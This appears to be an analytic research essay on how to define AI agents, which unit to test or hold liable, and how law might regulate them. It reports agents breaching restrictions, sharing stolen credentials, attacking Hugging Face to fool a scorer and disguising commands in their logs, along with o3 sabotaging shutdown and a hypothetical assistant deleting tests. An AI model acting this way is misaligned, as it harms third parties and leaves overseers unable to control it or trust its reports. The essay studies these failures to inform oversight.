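A condition isn't necessary if something that is clearly an agent lacks it. The small program that learned noughts and crosses, for example, is an agent but isn't composite. Adaptation isn't necessary either. If a sedative stopped a woman from learning anything for an hour, she would still be an agent, able to find her coat and hold a conversation. One could reply that she keeps the ability to learn and has only temporarily lost the use of it, but she would still be an agent if the loss were permanent.

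The usual counterexample to the anticipation condition is the bacterium. Biehl notes that many authors count bacteria as minimal agents. This counterexample is weaker than the sedated woman because some biologists deny that bacteria are agents.

The emergence condition, by contrast, is too easy to meet. If someone cuts a slime mould in two, each half can find food, so the mould has no special ability that its halves lack, although it has many that its molecules lack. Any agent has emergent capabilities if one divides it into small enough parts, so the condition is necessary but does little to distinguish agents from other systems.

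Of the five conditions, only purpose looks both necessary and informative. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, state that an entity without a goal is not an agent. They also mention philosophers who think that someone can act without any prior intention, for example by jumping up to dance when music starts. But the dancer has many other goals, so this is an unplanned action by an agent that has goals.

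The five conditions may not be sufficient for agency. A cook and her oven together meet all five, but hardly anyone would count the pair as a second agent in addition to the cook. The pair contains an agent, can bake a cake although neither could do so alone, changes what it does when the recipe or the ingredients change, acts on predictions about when the cake will be ready, and does better next time.

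The definition counts the cook and her oven as an agent because it has no requirement about boundaries. Biehl avoids the problem by first picking out entities and then looking for agents among them, and Barandiaran and his co-authors require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) draws on their account but leaves out that requirement, listing only interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. Another option is to rule out any whole that meets the conditions only because one of its parts does. That would exclude the pair, but perhaps also a firm whose owner makes every decision.

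A system that uses predictions to choose must favour some predicted results over others, so an anticipatory system is purposive in at least a thin sense. A purposive system need not be anticipatory, as the thermostat shows. Adaptation implies neither purpose nor anticipation. A river that deepens its channel in a flood will respond differently to the next flood, but it has no goals and makes no predictions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* would call this drift, because it counts a change as adaptive only if the change serves the system's commitments.

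Miehling and colleagues adopt Kenton and colleagues' causal test for whether a system is purposive. A system must change its policy to pass, so under this test purpose and adaptation are nearly the same condition, and the definition has closer to four conditions than five.

Most cells in the table are matters of degree, so two people could agree on how well a system meets each condition and still disagree about the last column if they combine the scores differently. For example, a system that meets all five conditions to a degree of 0.9 scores 0.9 overall if the weakest condition sets the score, but $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ if the scores are multiplied.

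### Profiles instead of verdicts

One response is to give up the last column. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes each system by its position on five dimensions, most of which have a minimal and a more demanding level:

- Goal-directedness. At the minimum, the system seeks or maintains some state in many situations, as a bacterium does and a pocket calculator doesn't. At a higher level, it represents how good each outcome is separately from which actions lead to it, and works out what to do from both.
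- Autonomy. At the minimum, the system can start acting without someone else's prompt. At a higher level, its behaviour depends more on what it has learned than on what its designer or its genes supplied.
- Efficacy. The system can affect the world without someone else acting on its behalf.
- Planning. The system has learned to value steps that are useful only because of what they make possible later. Hard-wired sequences don't count.
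- Intentionality. The system acts for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on its own reasons and then endorse or reject them.

Three of these overlap with the five conditions. Goal-directedness is close to purpose, planning to anticipation, and the higher level of autonomy to adaptation. None of them corresponds to composition or emergence, and the five conditions include nothing like efficacy or the ability to start acting unprompted. A panel of experts that meets only on request and can only write reports could satisfy all five conditions.

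Dung doesn't assume that it always makes sense to ask which of two systems has more agency, and this suits the cases in the table. A bacterium starts acting by itself, while an ordinary coding assistant waits for a task, but the assistant plans far better. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, has very little efficacy but has all the other dimensions in full. Answering only "no" for the bacterium and "yes" for the firm leaves out such differences.

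Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose profiles made for regulating AI. They score autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality from 0 to 5, and they worked through four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

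These language models are now old, and the scores are judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is still useful. The car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less generality, so neither is simply more of an agent than the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that profiles change. Adding tools, memory or longer reasoning can raise several scores without changing the underlying model.

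Their efficacy score combines how much a system can change its environment with what kind of environment it is. A system with a small range of actions gets 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one (where it affects the real world only through people) and 3 in a physical one. Greater control raises the score. But a coding assistant that deletes a company's customer records doesn't fit any of the three kinds, because it is not in a simulation, needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object in the relevant sense. Such actions are now one of the most common ways for an AI system to affect the world.

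In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Brinnae Bent requires an agent to have lasting effects, adjustable goals and persistent awareness of state. Bent then places systems that meet these minimum requirements on five scales, for environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal complexity and temporal coherence. Bent also says that pursuing a goal must involve planning and carrying out several steps, so something like anticipation is compulsory, while adaptation is a matter of degree. These requirements would exclude the bacterium but might still admit the woman under sedation.

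*The AI Agent Index* (2025) catalogues such systems without choosing a definition. It includes systems that show, to a significant degree, a combination of properties such as reaching a goal without detailed instructions and acting with little human mediation. This approach is sensible for a catalogue, where a borderline entry does little harm, but less helpful to someone who has to apply a rule only to agents.

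### Two definitions from 2026

Two recent proposals keep a threshold but put it in different places. Ian Foster's *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* defines an agent by four items, written as a tuple:

$$(G, \Pi, M, E)$$

$G$ is a goal, which may be vague or change over time. $\Pi$ is a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the system runs. $M$ is memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, and $E$ is the set of actions and observations available to the system.

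Of the five conditions, the policy generator does the most to separate agents from other systems. Foster contrasts it with a Kubernetes operator, a program that manages other programs on a group of computers. If an operator has to keep three copies of a website running and one crashes, it starts another. It runs for months, acts unprompted and has a goal, but a developer wrote its rule in advance. A coding assistant that receives a strange bug report, however, puts together a series of searches and tests that nobody wrote in advance.

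Foster acknowledges that the language model inside the assistant is itself a fixed function, so the contrast can't simply be between fixed and changing systems. He describes a continuum from fixed procedures, through adjustable policies and planners, to open-ended generation of new courses of action. Planners are difficult to distinguish from AI agents, since a program called Remote Agent was already making plans for a spacecraft about 25 years ago. Foster answers that engineers had given such planners an explicit model of what each action does, whereas today's agents often have to find out what a tool does while using it. By this standard, a chess program falls short however well it plays, because its engineers supplied the rules.

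João Dias Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* requires five elements, each at least in part:

- standing intent, a commitment that persists and guides what the system does;
- situated perception, an up-to-date picture of its situation;
- significance appraisal, a judgement of how much the situation matters;
- constrained selection, a choice among permitted actions;
- feedback with revision, a response to the results.

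Most borderline cases depend on whether the system has appraisal. Even partial appraisal requires a system to use more than the current input, such as memory or a prediction of what an action would cause, and to weigh how much the situation matters instead of applying a fixed rule. Suppose a program forwards an email at once if the sender is on a list of important people and the calendar shows a meeting. It uses stored knowledge, but it has no appraisal because it only checks whether a condition holds.

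A chatbot without memory fails too. It may refuse a harmful request, but it bases the refusal on the request alone. A chat assistant that remembers earlier conversations and considers what a tool might do before using it barely passes. In Ferreira's scoring, the two systems differ on only one of the elements he lists, and that difference determines whether the system is an agent. He recommends flagging such borderline scores and reporting the alternative verdict.

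The ordinary coding assistant passes both tests. It has a goal, generates its own course of action, keeps a memory file and uses tools, so it has all of Foster's four items. Ferreira gives a coding agent full marks for standing intent and for feedback, because it keeps working on a task and corrects itself until it finishes or gets stuck. He gives it partial marks for appraisal, on the strength of the checks it makes before risky actions. The definitions come apart if one removes a feature:

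| Version of the coding assistant | Five conditions | Foster's tuple | Ferreira's elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| With subagents, memory file and risk checks | agent | agent | agent |
| Without subagents | not an agent | agent | agent |
| Without the memory file | not an agent | probably not | agent |
| With a fixed list of banned commands instead of risk checks | agent | agent | probably not |

Without its memory file, the assistant can still remember what it did earlier in a session, but nothing carries over to the next one. That matters to Foster and bears on the adaptive condition. It matters less to Ferreira, who judges a task-bound agent by what it does during the task. The last row is uncertain because the assistant might still predict whether an edit will pass the tests, which is arguably a partial appraisal.

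These differences come from what each definition is for. Foster wants to know which programs operating systems and programming languages can't yet handle, namely those whose behaviour nobody can inspect in advance. Ferreira is interested in assistants that accompany a person all day and must judge when to interrupt. For both purposes, it doesn't matter whether the assistant has subagents. The five-part definition best suits someone studying how groups of AI systems fail, for whom subagents matter a great deal.

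### When connected parts become an agent

Ferreira argues that agency depends on how a system's components work together, so a system can have a model, memory, tools, plans and goals and still not behave like an agent. This raises the question of what happens when someone supplies the components separately.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and a co-author divide an agent into four components: goals, awareness of the situation, the capacity to plan and the capacity to carry out plans. These may be inseparable within a person, but people already rely on others for some of them. Someone who asks a coach for advice keeps her own goals and acts for herself, but the coach does part of her planning. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goals. A listed company may get its goal from the law, its plans from its board and its actions from its staff.

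In principle, an AI system could provide excellent plans without wanting anything. It would take in a goal and a description of the situation and return an action. People can do something similar. For example, a homeowner might work out how she would break into her own house so that she can choose better locks. It is an open question whether developers can train a very capable planner without also giving it goals that bias its plans.

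Eric Drexler made a related argument about AI as a whole in 2019. As *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) summarises it, superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each limited to a task, than from one all-purpose agent. A translation service, a design service and a forecasting service could do far more together than any of them could alone. They would still be tools, and people would decide what to use them for.

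*Distributional AGI Safety* extends the idea to what it calls a patchwork, a group of AI agents that are not generally intelligent individually but whose complementary skills add up to general intelligence. Such groups might arise for economic reasons, since a specialised agent may be cheaper than a general one for many jobs. The paper also compares groups of AI agents to corporations, so its patchwork is closer to the firm in the table than to a toolbox.

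Suppose a written goal, a planning service, a forecasting service and a program that can run commands are all separate. Someone could connect them in stages to see when a set of tools becomes an agent.

At first, a woman is the agent and the services are her tools. She carries information between them, asks for a plan, checks the forecast and decides which commands to run. If a command fails, she thinks of another approach.

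Next, she writes a script that sends the goal to the planner and runs the plan it returns. The system now acts without her, but if the first command fails, the script either crashes or runs the rest of the plan anyway. Wooldridge saw the same weakness in ordinary computer procedures.

Then she adds a few lines that send the results back to the planner and repeat the process until the goal is met. The system is now purposive, because it tries another route if someone blocks one, and all four items start working toward the new goal if someone rewrites it. If the planner also drops plans that are forecast to fail, the system is anticipatory. One more line that saves lessons for later plans would make it adaptive. It is composite only if one of the services is itself an agent, but whether it is composite hardly matters for predicting what it will do next.

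The biggest change therefore comes from closing the loop around the goal, which does not require changing any of the services. The boundary is still not perfectly sharp, because a loop can work badly. If the planner ignores half of the results it receives, the goal only partly organises what the system does, as with the language models that measured their blocks too few times.

The woman would know what she had built, since she wrote the loop. Such a system would be harder to notice if the loop ran through several companies. One company's agent might post jobs on a marketplace, a second company's agent might accept them and hire others, and their results might determine which jobs the first agent posts next. Each company would see only its own part. Checking the agents one by one wouldn't help much. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that the capability belongs to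 the network and not to any single member. *Institutional AI* (2026) adds that communication, delegation and trade between agents can produce collusion as well as new abilities, and can leave it unclear who contributed what.

Not every such loop is an agent. Automated traders that react to each other's prices also form a loop, but they may produce only price swings that serve no purpose, much as drivers produce a traffic jam. To tell the difference, someone would have to disturb the network and see whether it compensates, for instance by removing one agent and checking whether the others find a substitute and return to the same result. A company can run this test on its own team of agents, but perhaps nobody has the access or authority to run it on a network that spans many companies.

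*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes monitoring such networks for gradual changes in behaviour and for signs of collusion. This could reveal that something had changed, but it would be weaker evidence that the network had a goal, since members can drift together because they all received the same software update. It would be stronger evidence if several unrelated interventions had failed in the same way, with the network reaching the same result by a new route each time. Someone would have to compare those failures to see the pattern, and different companies might hold the records.

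## Which system to test, align and hold responsible

A network that spans many companies is an extreme case, but a similar problem arises within a single product. A developer may spend weeks testing a language model, but the model is only part of the assistant that later edits a customer's files. Since the tests, the assistant may also have added to its memory file or written itself a tool. This difference between what was tested and what is used also makes it harder to align the assistant (make it pursue what people want) and complicates lawsuits over what it did.

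### Five candidates

With the coding assistant, there are at least five systems that someone could test, align or hold responsible:

- The weights, which every copy of the model shares.
- A running instance, which is one run of the model on one growing text, from the human's request to the closing message.
- The scaffolded system, which adds the loop, the tools and the memory file, and lasts from one session to the next.
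- The team, which includes any subagents and any agents from other companies that work on the same job.
- The organisation that runs the team, with its staff, its approval rules and whatever it rewards.

Suppose the developer wants to know whether the assistant will cheat by changing a test instead of repairing the code. The developer gives the model 1,000 short requests with an easy opportunity to cheat, and it never does. This result shows how the weights behave in short conversations. But an instance then changes a test three hours into a real session, when its context is full of failed repairs and includes an instruction to finish by five o'clock.

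The developer adds long sessions to the trials and removes the problem through training. The next failure comes from the memory file. In March, an instance correctly noted there that the date tests were outdated. Someone fixed the tests in April, but the note stayed in the file. In May, a new instance, which would never alter a test it had reason to trust, reads the note and deletes the test for the year 1900.

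A team of subagents can delete the same test even if each one does its job. One subagent might be allowed to edit only code and another only tests. If the first reports that the test for 1900 looks wrong, and the second has instructions to rely on the first about dates, the second deletes the test. The company could require a human to approve every change to a test. In the developer's trials, the reviewer got ten requests a day and read them, but the customer's reviewer gets 300 a day and approves them all.

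A failure also doesn't show which level needs fixing. Retraining the model would leave the note in the memory file, and a model that often tries to cheat may do no harm in a scaffold that prevents it from changing tests.

### What a test of one model can show

If a test shows that a model can do something alone, a team that includes the model can probably do it too. A negative result is much weaker evidence about what the team can't do, because the team may have emergent capabilities.

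Tests of how often a model misbehaves are also hard to extend to a team. Suppose an agent discovers and uses a forbidden shortcut in one session out of 1,000. If 1,200 such agents work separately, about one of them will use it, and the chance that at least one finds it is

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70$$

If the agents can exchange messages, the one that finds the shortcut can tell the others, so there may be a 70% chance that all 1,200 learn it. Tests of single agents could miss this even if they measured the rate perfectly. The tester would also struggle to rule out such a low rate. After 1,000 sessions without a violation, the tester can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. At 0.3%, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds the shortcut is about 97%.

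A system that rewrites its memory or tools creates a different problem, because a test covers only the version the tester had. Retesting after every change is impractical if an assistant adds a line to its memory file each session. Testers can instead test versions the assistant might become. For example, they could put misleading notes in the memory file and see which ones lead the assistant to delete tests. They can't try every note, but the results would apply to more than one version. The developer could then retest whenever a similar note appears, or remove the assistant's permission to delete tests. Safeguards should be kept where the assistant can't edit them, since anything it can edit may change before the next test.

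### The Hugging Face incident

The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much communication between agents can matter. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work independently on a very hard test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 joined the attack. People gave each agent its test task, but the plan to attack Hugging Face came from other agents.

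TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's settings allowed neither internet access nor messages between agents, but the agents got around both restrictions. One found Hugging Face login details left exposed on the internet and shared them with the group, so the others didn't have to find them, much as in the calculation above.

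Three outside investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Cotra (2026) gives a more personal account in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or several subagents of one agent, and had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. The agents already had a general way to get the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer so that they could fool it.

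Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and several ended their runs early as a result. This behavior would have been hard to predict from their assigned tasks alone.

The group's work also outlasted individual members. Axios reports that the agent that created the message board handed its work to a successor with more resources as its own computing budget ran down, and the successor then assigned jobs to others. This is fairly good evidence that the group had a goal, though the evidence would be stronger if the agent had been removed unexpectedly instead of arranging its own replacement.

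The incident also shows why testers who rely on an agent's own record of its actions need a second record that the agent can't write to. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command when it ran another. Cotra thinks these were mostly small, fairly obvious trials, but more extensive disguises might have been harder to detect.

### What developers disclose

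Outsiders often can't tell which unit a developer has tested. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including chat assistants with tools, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

| Public information | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
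| Scores on tests of ability | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent and not only on its model | 4 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For most of the others, a customer could at best read a report on the underlying model, if there was one.

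These figures cover only what developers disclose, and a developer may run tests without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues did no testing themselves, and only four developers sent substantive comments. The index also covers only products the public can use, so it would not have included the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Almost all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. This makes testing models more worthwhile, because customers can learn something about many products from a few thorough evaluations. It also means a flaw in one model can affect many products at once.

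Sometimes nobody is well placed to test the finished agent. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers set up agents by filling in templates. The customer can't inspect the model, while HubSpot doesn't know every use the agent will be put to. The choice of unit can also affect whether an agent can be stopped, because some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents but not a particular one.

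### Whose goals count

The same system can seem aligned under one description and misaligned under another. For example, an economist might call a software repair firm staffed entirely by AI agents aligned because it obeys the rules of its market, responds to prices and makes money for its shareholders. A decision theorist might agree because the firm's behaviour perfectly matches its written objective. A researcher who studies cooperation might call it misaligned because the firm and its competitors all skip checks to deliver sooner, which leaves every customer with worse software. A biologist might also call it misaligned because all its agents run on the same model, so one bad update could disable the whole firm.

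This is a good reason not to rely on one description, but the four observers don't contradict each other. They judge the firm by different standards: profit, the written objective, the customers' interests and the ability to survive a shock. If we call a firm aligned, we also need to say with whom and about what. The choice of description matters more when we choose a remedy, because the economist might propose fines for bad repairs, the decision theorist a new objective, and the biologist a second model.

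The goals of the firm may also differ from those of its agents, and giving every agent the firm's goals isn't always best. A reviewer whose only goal is to find faults and a programmer whose only goal is to finish may together produce better software than two agents whose goal is the firm's success. Courts similarly rely on lawyers who each argue for one side. Well-meaning agents can also form a harmful system, as with the two subagents that deleted the test for 1900. Levine likewise treats cooperativeness as something that emerges from a society of humans and AIs and that no single AI has in isolation.

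To predict what will happen, it helps to look at goals at whichever level gives the best predictions. In the July incident, that was often the group. Whether the result is good depends on how it affects people, not on the goals of the parts or the whole.

Aligning a system's parts with the whole can remove a safeguard. Levine argues that large institutions stay roughly in line with human interests because they are, for now, made up of humans. A clerk who receives an outrageous order can refuse it, report it or resign, but an AI agent that faithfully serves the firm's objective might do none of these.

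The choice of unit matters for a single model too. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that whether an AI resists being switched off may depend on what it treats as itself. If all copies of a model share the same goals, ending one conversation hardly affects those goals. In 2025, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of its first 100 trials. Among models that already resisted, resistance became more common when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. This might show that they cared about their copies, but mentioning a last surviving copy may also prompt a model to continue a familiar story.

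Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly to discourage such resistance. Arbel and colleagues note that the promise won't work as intended if the weights are the wrong unit to preserve. For example, preserving the weights does little for an instance whose goal came from one conversation, because the weights contain no trace of that goal.

### Counting AIs in law

Arbel and colleagues begin with a story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, sends out a group of small, cheap agents and works with a device that runs the house. Three months later, the FBI tells him his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the copy that approved the route. It isn't clear whether this story contains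 one AI agent, 18 or several dozen.

The law might need to identify AIs in two ways. "Thin" identity connects each action to a responsible human. "Thick" identity sorts AIs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the unit that did the harm, much as it punishes a shop employee who commits murder and not only the shop. Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is necessary but insufficient, because even careful people can't foresee or monitor every decision their agents make.

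They use twins, Anna and Betty, to show why the units must follow the goals. If Anna is blamed for whatever Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. But suppose each twin is satisfied as long as either of them succeeds. Punishing only one won't deter them, because the other can carry on, so the law has to treat them as a single agent.

In the Hugging Face case, thin identity was easy to establish because all the agents belonged to OpenAI. The company is responsible for how it ran them even if, as it wrote, they could "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Thick identity would be much harder to establish, because one could count 1,200 agents that exchanged messages, 700 that attacked, or a single group.

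Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to avoid having to count AIs. It would be a legal person that humans own and AIs run, and it could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited permissions to other AIs, such as to spend up to $100. A bank would check each permission against a public registry. Whatever an AI did with a valid permission would count as the act of the A-corp, so the bank wouldn't need to know which AI it was dealing with or whether it was the same one as before. The registry would also name the human owners, which would provide thin identity.

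Thick identity is meant to develop by itself. AIs need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, and a manager that shares its key with an AI that has different goals may lose both. Managers therefore have a reason to choose partners with the same goals, and A-corps whose managers choose badly will tend to go bankrupt. The survivors should behave as if each had one coherent set of goals, so the threat of damages should influence them. In effect, the proposal would turn loosely connected AIs into firms, which meet the five conditions better than any other system considered earlier.

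Several legal scholars propose the opposite. Lynn LoPucki argues for banning algorithms from running businesses, because he expects such businesses to be useful mostly for crime. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl want responsibility to remain with humans and the firms that deploy AI. Arbel and colleagues also consider the objections that they treat AIs too much like people, that an AI might behave well only until it can safely stop, and that AI-run companies could gradually take power from humans. They answer the first objection by arguing that deterrence requires AIs only to adjust their behaviour to costs and benefits, not to have feelings.

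That reply is reasonable for an AI with long-term goals. But an instance that wants only to finish a repair by five o'clock has no use for the A-corp's money next year, so a later lawsuit may not deter it. Deterrence also depends on how much an A-corp has to lose. Suppose one with $10,000 can gain $5,000 by taking a 10% risk of causing $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100,000, but the A-corp can lose at most $15,000, including the gain, so its expected loss is only $1,500 and the risk is worth taking for it. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for owners, though they note that courts can make owners pay if a company has too little capital. Requiring a minimum amount of capital or insurance would also help.

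The argument about resources is weaker still if AIs can take what they need. The agents in July owned nothing. They ran on computers that OpenAI paid for and broke into servers that belonged to someone else. Legitimate sellers might refuse to deal with unregistered AIs, but those AIs could still steal. The registry and the limited permissions seem more useful than the theory of deterrence, since they would help investigators trace actions even if no AI ever responded to a fine.

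### Official definitions

*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven official and industry frameworks and reports that there is no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. It finds the clearest official description in guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions. That guidance reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several subagents. The definitions the paper quotes from the EU's AI Act, the OECD, the US standards institute NIST and Britain's data protection regulator don't mention multiple agents.

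Osmond and Jego object that a single model with tools and a loop already poses the relevant risks. The European description therefore has the same weakness as the composite condition. Both leave out a coding assistant without subagents, however much damage it could do.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a team, but the Act assigns duties to a "provider", who develops the system, and a "deployer", who uses it. A business might take a free model from one company, put it in a loop and connect it to a live database. Osmond and Jego argue that the Act gives no clear way to decide who is liable for what the combination does. Arbel and colleagues see a similar gap in California's law on advanced AI. It requires developers to assess the risk that a model will escape human control, but doesn't specify how to attribute an escape involving millions of instances.

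Osmond and Jego also criticise official definitions for using human-like terms. Britain's regulator describes systems that "plan, reason, take actions and learn", and worries that their purposes may be too broad. Osmond and Jego answer that a language model performs probabilistic inference, not reasoning, and that if it reads private data it doesn't need, a developer gave it too much access. This usefully directs attention to someone who can fix the problem. But their own proposed definition uses human-like terms too, describing a system that pursues goals, perceives its context, plans and adapts. Blaming access alone also overlooks the agents' behaviour. The gaps in OpenAI's safeguards mattered so much because the agents were looking for ways around them.

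Some of their technical objections also go too far. Autonomy comes in levels, though they deny this because the important change is from a single output to a continuing loop. An assistant that needs approval for every edit has less autonomy than one that needs approval only to delete files, even though both run in a loop. They also doubt that NIST's testing methods can validate a system whose steps nobody can predict. Testers can't check every path in advance, but they can measure how often the results stay within set limits.

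### Rules without the word "agent"

Regulators could avoid many of these disputes by regulating capabilities, permissions and effects. For example, a rule might bar software from deleting customer records without a named employee's approval. It would apply to a simple script, a coding assistant and a team of 50 agents, and would still apply after the assistant rewrote its memory. Nobody would have to decide what counts as an agent or how many there are. Much of OpenAI's response to the July incident takes this approach. TechCentral.ie reports that the company will restrict internet access, isolate its test environments better, monitor the agents' written reasoning more closely and make it easier to pause activity when staff can't quickly explain an alert.

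This approach doesn't entirely remove the problem of choosing a unit, because agents can combine their permissions. Suppose one agent may read customer records but not send email, and another may send email but not read the records. Each complies with a rule against one program doing both, but if they can exchange messages, together they can email the records to anyone. Checking every group is laborious, since ten agents form 1,013 groups of two or more. A cautious regulator could instead treat all agents that can communicate as one unit with their combined permissions. This would overestimate what some groups can do, but it wouldn't require anyone to decide whether the group is an agent.

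Rules about effects penalize damage only after it happens, which is too late if the damage is irreversible. Rules about capabilities can become outdated when someone adds a tool to an old model. Rules about permissions are therefore probably the best starting point, as long as the regulator checks what the software can do and not just what its settings allow. The agents in July, for example, could send each other messages even though their settings did not allow it.

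Testers still need the idea of a goal, because closing one route may not stop a system that has a goal. The agents in July used at least four message boards inside OpenAI's systems and at least two places on the open internet, so closing one of these would probably not have stopped them. A commenter on Cotra's post doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, since the agents may just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. Both descriptions suggest testing the software by giving it a strong reason to break the rule and then looking for routes that nobody thought to close.
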